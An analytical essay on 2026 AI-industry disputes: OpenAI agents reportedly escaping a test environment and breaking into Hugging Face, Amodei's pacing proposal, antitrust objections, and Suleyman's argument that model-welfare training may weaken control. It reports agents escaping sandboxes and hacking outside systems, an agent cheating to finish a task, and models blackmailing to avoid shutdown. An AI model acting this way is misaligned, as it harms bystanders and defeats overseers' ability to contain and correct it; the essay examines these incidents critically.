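In July 2026, the month Altman mocked Anthropic's film, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" (Stokel-Walker, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

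Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training its own models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later told a podcast that AI companies might need to practise pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement that month about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which they said the world lacked. Many of the signatories presumably owned shares in companies that a slowdown would make less valuable.

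The leaders were now warning about their own models, and most of the people who accused them of bad motives were outside the leaders' companies.

### Amodei declines to attack OpenAI

On 15 September, Amodei said at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, that when one carmaker's brakes fail, every carmaker should stop and check its own practices. He said it was very tempting to attack a competitor as dangerous, but more responsible for Anthropic to examine its own record, according to Antena 3's *Război între Anthropic și Nvidia pe tema AI*, a Romanian summary of The Guardian's report. He added that Anthropic had not had a major incident like this one but was surely not perfect.

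Amodei had given in to that temptation in his February Pentagon memo. His new remark was more generous, though it also reminded the audience that the worst incident was OpenAI's.

The evidence supports his point that the problem extended beyond OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* reports that by late September Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which one of its models hacked an outside system, and Google had confirmed that its Gemini models hacked three companies earlier in the year. ITPro's *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all used the same testing company before their agents escaped. If that company's test environments were badly built, some of the incidents may have had a fairly ordinary cause that better engineering could fix.

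### What "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed

Three days before the conference, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He thought that agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

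He proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess both finished models and the processes that train them. Amodei suggested METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as one possible evaluator. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever its competitors did.
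2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that parts of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Under pacing in this sense, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. The other steps depend on the evaluators, because a company that cannot see inside its competitors' labs has little reason to believe that they have slowed down. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks.

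Amodei also wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Although a cynic could note that a general slowdown in 2026 would help Anthropic preserve its position among the leaders, Amodei has at least dismissed a pause that would have suited him. Anthropic was behind OpenAI in 2023, and the pause proposed in that year's letter would have held back OpenAI's next model and let Anthropic catch up.

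Amodei described the agents in the Hugging Face attack as a fanatically devoted collective. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had not gone rogue, because it had been given a task and had cheated to complete it. They disagree about what was going on inside the system, but that may matter little to a company whose computers an agent has broken into. Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months is easier to judge. It covers what AI agents will be able to do between March and September 2027, so outsiders will be able to compare it with tests of the models that exist by then.

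Altman and Musk endorsed the essay within hours. IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right" despite his earlier attacks on Anthropic. Musk had a commercial reason to be friendly, because Anthropic was by then a major customer of his data centres.

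Musk soon qualified his support. He said research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding finished products would address neither of Amodei's worries, because AI systems help build their successors inside the laboratories and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

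### Huang's charge that the companies want relief from the law

Huang spoke at Dreamforce on the same day as Amodei and told companies to run as fast as they could. A few days later he told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He said it made no sense for the people building AI to frighten the public about it, so "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he also said he did not know their motives (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

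Huang's inference is weak, because founders who expect others to build dangerous AI anyway can build it themselves and still sincerely warn about it. He also objected that the predictions were not grounded in science. He was right that nobody has scientific evidence for extinction by a particular year, but he also had none for putting the probability at exactly zero.

In the same interview he did suggest a motive. He said people who read between the lines would see that the companies were "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". He meant laws on product liability, damage and unauthorized entry into computers, which he thought covered the recent incidents.

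The companies had asked for relief from one existing law, antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. In his essay, Amodei requested a narrow exemption from it. That exemption would not have excused a company from paying for damage its agents did, and Huang would have a stronger case if he could name a company that had asked to be excused from paying. He could also argue that safety rules weaken liability even if nobody intends them to, because a company that meets an official standard can tell a court that it took reasonable care.

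The companies also had a grievance about export controls. Earlier that summer, Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with them, and the government had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Fortune described these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. A company that has lost weeks of sales has a good commercial reason to want predictable testing. This is a more plausible selfish motive than escaping liability. Predictable tests would also benefit the public because they are easier for outsiders to examine.

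Huang also has an obvious financial interest. Demand for Nvidia's chips had made it the world's most valuable company, worth $5.3 trillion, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*. When the interviewer asked why Americans should trust him, he answered that Nvidia's success depended on the safe use of its products, an argument Amodei could make equally well about Anthropic.

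Huang and Amodei disagreed less than their public remarks suggested. Huang accepted that safety concerns were legitimate and said that a company should not release a product it considers unsafe. He went further in an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, saying that if the laboratories really could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". This was surprising because Nvidia would lose some of its largest customers if the labs closed, although he plainly did not expect that to happen.

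Huang and Amodei disagreed about whether each company can be relied on to restrain itself. Huang said it was entirely within a chief executive's power not to launch an unsafe product. Amodei thought competition made that too hard, so he wanted everyone to slow down together. The Hugging Face attack is a problem for Huang's argument because the agents did the damage before OpenAI had launched anything. He could answer that a better test environment would have contained them, and he did say companies should build such environments well. But OpenAI already had strong reasons to prevent its agents from breaking into another company, and it failed to do so.

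Mark Zuckerberg separately argued that competition and legal liability are enough to keep AI safe. Competition rewards a company for making its product safe for its own customers. It does much less to protect bystanders such as Hugging Face, which did not choose OpenAI's product and cannot punish the company by switching to another. Liability can protect bystanders if they can identify who harmed them and the company can afford to pay. Damage on the scale Amodei feared might exceed what any AI company could pay. Zuckerberg had an interest in resisting new rules, because Meta was developing frontier models and its agents were among those that had escaped from tests. His faith in liability is also hard to reconcile with Meta's opposition in 2024 to SB 1047, which would have increased the company's liability for harm done with its models.

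### Opposite charges about China

Chinese state media accused the American companies of trying to contain China. They speak for a government whose own companies compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, but they could point to Amodei's public statements to support the accusation. In his essay, he promises that coordinated pacing would let companies make AI safer "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". His second step covers only democratic countries, and he had been arguing since 2025 for restricting the chips China can buy.

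President Trump accused the companies of nearly the opposite, calling talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Trump also had an interest, because AI had been driving much of the country's economic growth and he had made deals with several technology companies.

If American companies slowed down alone, Chinese companies would have more time to catch up. If the United States also tightened its chip controls or acted against distillation, Chinese companies might fall further behind despite the slowdown. Amodei favoured combining a slowdown with such measures, so the Chinese charge describes his aims better than Trump's does. But someone who wants to preserve a national lead may also believe that AI is dangerous. In 2025 Amodei had said that American companies could use part of their lead to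 work on safety, and he made the same argument in his essay, when the danger seemed closer.

Huang had a commercial interest in this question too. He told CBS News that every chip company should "compete for the world", and he objected to bans on selling American technology in China. The government still barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips there.

### Stock market listings and distraction

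An Associated Press report published by ABC News on 27 September suggested that the companies also stood to gain from the warnings because Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares and the midterm elections were approaching. Analysts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own supervision. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had recently paused training its most advanced models.

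Frightening the public does not obviously raise a share price. Anthropic's prospective investors would want to know how fast it could grow, and its chief executive had just promised to develop its product more slowly. Investors who believed him should have offered less for the shares, unless they expected a reputation for caution to attract enough business customers to make up for slower growth. Those who did not believe him might have concluded only that the product was very powerful. Anthropic's record listing in November shows that the warnings did not deter investors, but nobody knows what price the shares would have fetched without them.

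Altman gave a more direct answer on the day he endorsed Amodei's essay, when he told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 and that doing so would be "ill-advised" given the concerns about safety. But OpenAI may not have been about to do so anyway. As recently as August, its chief financial officer had told employees that a listing could come as early as 2027.

Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a different criticism. She said people were once again discussing extinction while neglecting present dangers, such as military AI systems that are already used to kill people. The Associated Press said the warnings might also distract from mass surveillance, hacking by uncontrolled agents and the environmental effects of data centres. Shoker works at a university research centre on security risks and would benefit if her subject got more attention,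 but she has much less at stake than the companies do.

The charge fits some of those subjects better than others. Amodei built his case around a hacking incident that had already happened, so he was hardly trying to make people forget it. The main risks his essay lists are loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. Military use is not among them, but after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February, it is hard to accuse the company of avoiding the subject. The charge is stronger against OpenAI, which accepted a Pentagon contract. Experiments can test whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms.

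### An advantage over smaller developers

The most common accusation was again regulatory capture. Huang had made it in January on the podcast No Priors, saying that companies asking governments for more regulation might not be acting in society's interest, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has a problem*. By September, Nvidia had a further interest in open-weight models because, according to Tom's Hardware, it had become the owner of Hugging Face, which many developers use to share them.

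Aidan Gomez, the Cohere leader who had rejected the 2023 pause, described Amodei's proposal as the latest attempt by Silicon Valley's established companies to shape regulation. If AI is so important, he wrote, "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Like Anthropic, Cohere sells AI models to businesses, so rules that favoured larger companies would hurt Gomez. He would also benefit from persuading customers that those companies were colluding.

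The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. On 15 September its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He said they were asking for barriers that would protect them from challengers. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Ferguson had no AI product to sell, but he served a president who had rejected new AI rules.

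Ferguson was right to consider the two requests together. If four large companies agree to slow down and nobody else has to, smaller companies can catch up and take their customers. The large companies can profit from a slowdown only if something holds the others back as well, and regulation could do that. A slowdown agreement without new rules would therefore be a poor way to crush small developers, while strict rules without an exemption would leave the large companies competing with one another. If they got both, they might be able to compete less.

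Whether Ferguson's suspicion is justified depends on whom the rules would cover. Amodei's proposals concern frontier companies, and an evaluator in every frontier laboratory would cost a start-up nothing until it built a frontier model. Like OpenAI's 2023 licensing plan, the proposal would spare small developers until they became a threat to the leaders. If Amodei is right about the danger, that is also when their models would become as dangerous as the leaders' models. His proposal therefore doesn't show whether he cared about competition or safety, since a rule written for either purpose would apply at that point.

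### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The standard example is companies agreeing to produce less so that they can all charge more. An agreement to improve AI more slowly resembles this, because subscribers would pay the same price for a weaker product than they would have had under competition, and the companies would save some of the cost of competing.

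Good intentions are not a defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price on the ground that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, so judges could not accept the argument that competition itself was harmful. Anyone who defends a joint slowdown by saying that the AI race is dangerous risks making the same argument.

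A hypothetical example shows why companies want such an agreement and why courts distrust it. Suppose two AI companies can each race or slow down, and higher scores are better for them.

| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Company A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A gets one more point by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So they both race and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if they both slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company that sincerely fears an accident faces these incentives, but so does one that wants to save money and stop fighting for customers. The public gains from an agreement that prevents accidents and loses from one that only makes products worse, and we can't tell from the companies' scores which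 kind of agreement it is.

Amodei wrote in his essay that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Some antitrust experts replied that companies could already cooperate to prevent catastrophes, and pointed to an earlier official statement that companies may share cybersecurity information. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

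They were partly talking about different kinds of cooperation. Sharing a warning about an attack does not reduce competition much, whereas an agreement on how fast to improve products reduces it directly. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the fear of antitrust enforcement may discourage even joint testing and other collaboration that plainly benefits the public. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, treats a coordinated pause as the hardest case and quotes a leading company's promise to slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably did so too. An antitrust lawyer may see an invitation to collude in what a safety researcher considers a sensible offer.

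By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By "moat-digging," the administration meant that the companies were trying to protect themselves from competitors. If the exemption they sought was that broad, it went beyond the conversations Amodei had mentioned and gave Ferguson's suspicion more support.

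On 18 September, six days after the essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action in federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI division was then called. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly through the public statements of 12 September, and that this reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They say the coordination began with the July employees' statement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

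The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety. They also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The plaintiffs and their lawyers have a financial interest in winning. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, did not dispute the danger and said that AI could kill everyone if the companies controlled safety through private agreements.

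The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, because companies may copy one another's announcements without breaking antitrust law. Musk's "Dario is right" did not commit him to anything. Lehane's remark about several weeks of talks may help the plaintiffs more, depending on what the companies discussed. The case had made little progress by late 2026. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case from the rest and send it to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to separate it (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

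### Alexander's answer to the cynics

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to these charges in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He argues that experts outside the large companies are as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". Alexander is not neutral, since he has written about the dangers of AI for many years and helped write the 2025 forecast *AI 2027* with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former OpenAI employees he cites.

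His main evidence of what experts think is a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Seventy-two percent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

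The survey is good evidence that company leaders did not invent the fear, but weaker evidence about the size of the danger. Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey. The wording also affects the answers. In the 2023 edition, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Experts at building AI are also not necessarily experts at forecasting its effects on society. Huang was answering a prediction of extinction by 2030, which is a much stronger claim than a 10 percent chance at some unspecified time.

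Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award. He writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton had worked at Google until he left to give his warning. He notes that the third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and is not worried. This could suggest that a financial interest leads people to dismiss the danger rather than exaggerate it, but LeCun dismissed it long before he had the company, so the company doesn't explain his opinion any more than Anthropic explains Amodei's.

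The evidence about Amodei is better. A 62-page record dated 27 October 2013, when he was not working in technology, shows him debating strategy for reducing the risk from superintelligent AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the subject, and others. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, the adviser behind the proposed coalition of laboratories. So Amodei had worked towards coordination between companies nine years before his essay, when he had no company of his own whose lead he could protect.

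Altman's record provides less evidence about his motives. He wrote to Musk about the danger of AI in 2015, before OpenAI existed, but afterwards he sometimes supported regulation and sometimes opposed it. His early fear does not explain why he returned to the subject in July 2026, though the attack on Hugging Face is a possible explanation without an ulterior motive.

Within a week of the essay, the leaders faced an antitrust suit and the suspicion of the FTC's chairman, and the president had called the danger a hoax. If they were plotting to win favours from Washington, they chose a bad way to do it. But companies sometimes misjudge their audience, and the leaders may have expected a warmer response.

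| Charge | What Alexander's evidence answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The leaders invented the danger to advertise their products | Most of the charge, since people with nothing to sell report similar fears | Whether companies choose when to repeat a real fear |
| They want relief from existing laws | Very little | What they ask of lawmakers in private |
| They want to shut out smaller developers | The claim that they made up the danger for this purpose | Whether a particular rule would burden newcomers more |
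| They want to contain China | Nothing, since Amodei openly wants to keep the American lead | Whether pacing would in fact preserve that lead |
| They want a higher share price | The claim that the fear began with the listings | The timing of the 2026 warnings |
| They want to distract from present harms | The claim that the fear is a pretence | Whether a sincere warning distracts people anyway |

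Alexander argues against the charge of a conspiracy, which is the easiest version to refute. LeCun complained in 2023 that talk of extinction helps lobbyists, which could be true without a conspiracy.

### Critics who gave something up

A few days before Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X and called for a pause in AI development. He wrote that AI developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Alexander reports that Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars and that he accused the industry of gambling with people's lives.

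Coxon's statement is stronger evidence against the charge of ulterior motives than anything Amodei could say for himself. Coxon was leaving Anthropic because he disapproved of what it was doing. If he had thought his colleagues were only pretending to be afraid, saying so would have greatly strengthened his criticism. Instead, he said that their fear was real and blamed them for carrying on regardless. However, he would have known more about the researchers he worked with than about the executives' private reasons.

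Others had made similar choices. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he believed this might cost him about $2 million in shares. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent. Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety with Amodei, left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit. He later said there was a 50 percent chance of doom soon after AI reached human level.

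Nobody who accused the companies of ulterior motives in 2026 is known to have given up anything comparable. Huang, Gomez and Zuckerberg made arguments that served the interests of the companies they run, and Ferguson and Trump agreed with each other. Shoker had left OpenAI, but she complained that the company talked about the wrong dangers.

Giving up money shows that a person is sincere, but not that they are right. Kokotajlo and Christiano worked at the same company and made similar sacrifices, but gave very different estimates. People who leave an AI company over fear of extinction are also a selected group, since less worried colleagues tend to stay and have no reason to announce it. The companies could also use such a resignation for their own purposes. The Associated Press reported that they saw Coxon's post as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious leaders, although he wanted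 them to stop.

### What the companies did

OpenAI cited its pause in training as proof that it was serious. It had paused once after the attack on Hugging Face. On 17 September it disclosed six more incidents of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a secure test environment again and that the company was pausing training for a second time. These pauses presumably slowed OpenAI relative to its competitors. But any company would need to stop and repair a test environment that had failed twice, whether or not it believed in pacing. A pause while its test environments were working would have been better evidence. OpenAI's representatives also said they had talked to Anthropic and Google about pausing development.

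Anthropic's main commitment was to the outside evaluators. Amodei said that they would have desks, badges and company laptops in Anthropic's offices, and "permissions mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have". He made this promise before any competitor had agreed to match it. If Anthropic keeps it, the evaluators could discover and report things that would embarrass the company. How useful they are will depend on whether they can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, and on what happens when they disagree with it about a release.

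The White House dismissed the warnings in September but later obtained its own voluntary commitment from AI companies. On 3 December it said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027, after the companies have to choose their auditors. An auditor that a company selects and pays has some reason to avoid offending it, a familiar problem in financial accounting. Nvidia joined the agreement after its chief executive said in September that the industry needed no new rules.

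## Accusations between companies that do business with each other, 2026

When Musk endorsed Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026, SpaceX was renting computing power to Anthropic for more than a billion dollars a month. A supplier or investor loses money if the other company suffers, so its leader has less to gain by calling that company's AI dangerous. If accusations were only a competitive tactic, they should soften once the accuser starts earning money from the target. Three leaders whose companies did business with Anthropic raised concerns about its models that year: Musk, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy.

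### Musk becomes Anthropic's supplier

In February Musk, complaining of bias, called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" and said Claude hated white and Asian people, heterosexuals and men. In early May Anthropic arranged to use more than 300 megawatts of computing power at Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, and soon added a second site, Colossus II, according to Verdict.

SpaceX disclosed the terms on 20 May in the paperwork for its share sale. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026, and either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* adds that the deal covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips and that the notice period could start only after three months, so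 the minimum commitment was six months.

| 2026 | What Musk said | Business between the companies |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's AI is "misanthropic and evil" | No computing contract announced |
| May | Described the new deal as a 180-day lease | Anthropic rents Colossus 1, then Colossus II |
| July | Amodei is "a very principled person" | Full monthly fee begins |
| September | "Dario is right" | Contract continues |
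| November | Joked that Anthropic might build the superintelligence it fears | Bloomberg identifies Anthropic as SpaceX's largest customer |

In November, IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reported from Anthropic's filings that the company might pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion. That is the maximum under several agreements that run to 2029, and Anthropic can reduce or cancel some of the spending under certain conditions. The May contract comes close to Bloomberg's $45 billion, with $43.75 billion for 35 months at the full fee and reduced fees for the first two months. The other $75 billion or so presumably comes from capacity outside that contract. Six months' fees under the May contract would have come to less than $7.5 billion.

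Anthropic's fees mattered to SpaceX. SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. One month of Anthropic's fees exceeded the division's revenue for that quarter. In the third quarter, one customer provided about 34.5 percent of SpaceX's total revenue. SpaceX's filing did not name the customer, but Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic.

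### Why Musk may have changed his tone

The contract is an obvious explanation for Musk's friendlier remarks, but not the only one. He had feared AI since at least 2014. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Musk pointed to a 2023 post in which he had called artificial general intelligence a "significantly higher risk than nuclear weapons", according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says He's Been 'Sounding the Alarm' on AI*. He and Amodei also shared an opponent, OpenAI.

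Musk's fear of AI and his feud with OpenAI can explain why he agreed with Amodei in September, but they can't by themselves explain why his tone had changed since February, when he was just as afraid and was already suing OpenAI. Two things had changed by September. Anthropic had begun paying SpaceX, and in July OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The attack might have convinced Musk that Amodei was right about the danger, but it can't explain why he had already agreed in May to supply a company whose AI he had called evil.

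The feud may still have helped bring about the contract. Musk's trial against OpenAI was under way when Anthropic took over Colossus 1, and SpaceX published the terms two days after he lost. Renting chips to Anthropic helped OpenAI's strongest competitor serve more customers. If Musk made the deal partly to hurt OpenAI, the same motive, rather than Anthropic's payments, may explain his kind words about Amodei.

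Musk's remarks also concerned different subjects, since someone can think both that Claude is biased against men and that AI companies should slow down. A slowdown is an odd thing for a supplier of computing power to endorse, because companies that train models more slowly may need fewer chips. The Nasdaq index fell 1.1 percent on the Monday after the essay, as investors reconsidered how much companies would spend on AI infrastructure. But Musk soon qualified his endorsement, saying that research was unlikely to slow.

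The November remark counts against the simplest commercial explanation, that the contract made Musk think well of Anthropic. An X user suggested that Anthropic might create the superintelligence it feared, and Musk replied, "The most entertaining outcome is the most likely, especially if ironic." Anthropic was providing a third of SpaceX's revenue when he made the joke. But the joke gave businesses no reason to stop using Claude, whereas the phrase "misanthropic and evil" might have.

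The change in his remarks shows that his hostility to Anthropic was not a settled judgement, so an outsider should give little weight to what he said in February. But one man's remarks can't show how much of the change came from money. They would be more informative if he kept praising Amodei after the contract ended, or if he treated Google, which also rents computing power from SpaceX, differently from competitors that pay him nothing.

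The contract may also have affected what Anthropic's employees say about Musk. Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks publicly criticized xAI over Grok 4 in 2025. Anthropic now depends on data centres that Musk can take back at 90 days' notice, and the public has no way of knowing whether its researchers are holding back similar criticism for that reason.

### Suleyman's warning about Claude

Microsoft owns shares in Anthropic, pays to use Claude in its own products and builds models that compete with Claude. According to *We must not sleepwalk* (Constantin, 2026), Suleyman said in June 2026 that Microsoft wanted to "eliminate" what it pays Anthropic.

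On 16 September, Suleyman published an essay against "model welfare", the idea that AI systems may have interests that people ought to protect. His main target was Claude's constitution, the document Anthropic uses to shape how Claude thinks and behaves. The constitution treats Claude's consciousness as uncertain. Suleyman argued that this creates "an epistemic hall of mirrors", in which Claude learns the idea in training and repeats it in persuasive first-person language, and Anthropic and its users then take Claude's words as a sign of an inner life.

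He then argued that the training is dangerous. Controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity would be hard enough, he wrote, but controlling something that believes it has rights "may well be impossible", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI bots become conscious?*. In another post on 1 November, he said such a system might put its own needs ahead of its task, deceive people and compete with them for scarce resources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it*.

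Suleyman is right that Claude's statements about its own consciousness are poor evidence of whether it is conscious. If a company trains a model on text suggesting that it may be conscious, the model will probably say that it may be, whether or not it is. Denials from a model trained to deny being conscious would be no better evidence. But this does not show that the training makes Claude hard to control, because a model could talk at length about its possible feelings and still let people switch it off.

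Anthropic says that whether Claude has experiences is an open question. It hired a researcher on model welfare in 2024, conducted a "retirement interview" with a model it was withdrawing, and let some Claude models end abusive conversations. In October 2026 it announced a rule against persistent, needless cruelty to its models. These measures are a small burden compared with the harm they would prevent if Claude can suffer, and they do not require anyone to believe that it can. Suleyman thinks the training that goes with them has a much more serious drawback, the loss of control.

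He particularly disliked a passage in which Anthropic says it wants Claude to feel free to act as a "conscientious objector" and refuse to help the company. The constitution lets Claude refuse work it considers seriously wrong, but tells it not to use deception or sabotage against human oversight and not to resist being shut down or retrained. Microsoft has been drafting its own code for AI behaviour, which would forbid systems to resist shutdown, pursue unauthorized objectives or avoid oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control*. The two companies therefore want much the same behaviour when someone tries to switch a model off, but they disagree about whether a model that has learned to consider its own welfare will still behave that way.

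### What the evidence says about control

Suleyman argues for his claim about control but has not tested it. The closest published experiment is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, from May 2026, in which Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well. Both kinds of training reduced misbehaviour in situations very different from the training material. This is some evidence against the idea that training on the constitution makes a model worse. But the study did not compare a constitution that discusses Claude's welfare with one that doesn't, so the passages about welfare could have made behaviour slightly worse while those about honesty and oversight produced all of the improvement.

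When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, models from both companies sometimes used blackmail to avoid being shut down. OpenAI did not train its models on Claude's constitution, so a model can resist shutdown without that training. Welfare training might still make the problem worse.

Researchers could test the claim by training two copies of a model on constitutions that differ only in what they say about the model's welfare, then counting how often each copy resists shutdown or evades monitoring. A large difference would strongly support Suleyman's claim. Finding no difference in today's models would not fully answer him, because he is worried about systems more capable than people.

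Suleyman's commercial interest explains his choice of target better than it explains his opinion. He had already called model welfare "dangerous" in August 2025 (Jackson, 2025, *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious is 'Dangerous'*), before Microsoft invested in Anthropic that November. In August, he stressed the harm to vulnerable people who come to believe a chatbot has feelings. The neuroscientist Anil Seth agreed that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious, but objected to Suleyman's description of such AI as inevitable and called it a design choice. Fortune (2025) noted that companies, including Microsoft, have a commercial motive to develop some of the features Suleyman warned about.

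By September 2026 Suleyman had more to gain from criticizing Claude by name. Microsoft was trying to replace Claude with its own cheaper models, and safety is a more attractive reason to give for that than cost. But Microsoft also owned shares in Anthropic, which was about to go public, so it would lose if the criticism hurt Anthropic. Because these interests conflict, they are a poor guide to his motives.

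Anthropic may also benefit from its position, because a chatbot that might have an inner life is more interesting than one that certainly does not. The investor Roger McNamee argues that companies describe their software as if it were a person to escape responsibility for what it does. His argument fits talk of "rogue" agents better than model welfare, because Anthropic's rule against cruelty restricts its customers but gives the company no obvious defence in court.

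Suleyman has said he would change his mind if new evidence emerged. He wrote that if consciousness started to appear in training, he would call for everyone to stop developing AI until they could design the consciousness out. Keeping that promise would cost Microsoft a great deal, but he is confident that consciousness is not appearing. He rejects what models report about themselves, and he did not say what else would count as a sign of consciousness.

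### Amazon's report on Fable 5

Musk and Suleyman criticized Anthropic in public, with no visible effect on its business. Amazon raised its concerns privately with the US government, and Anthropic took its best models offline within about a day.

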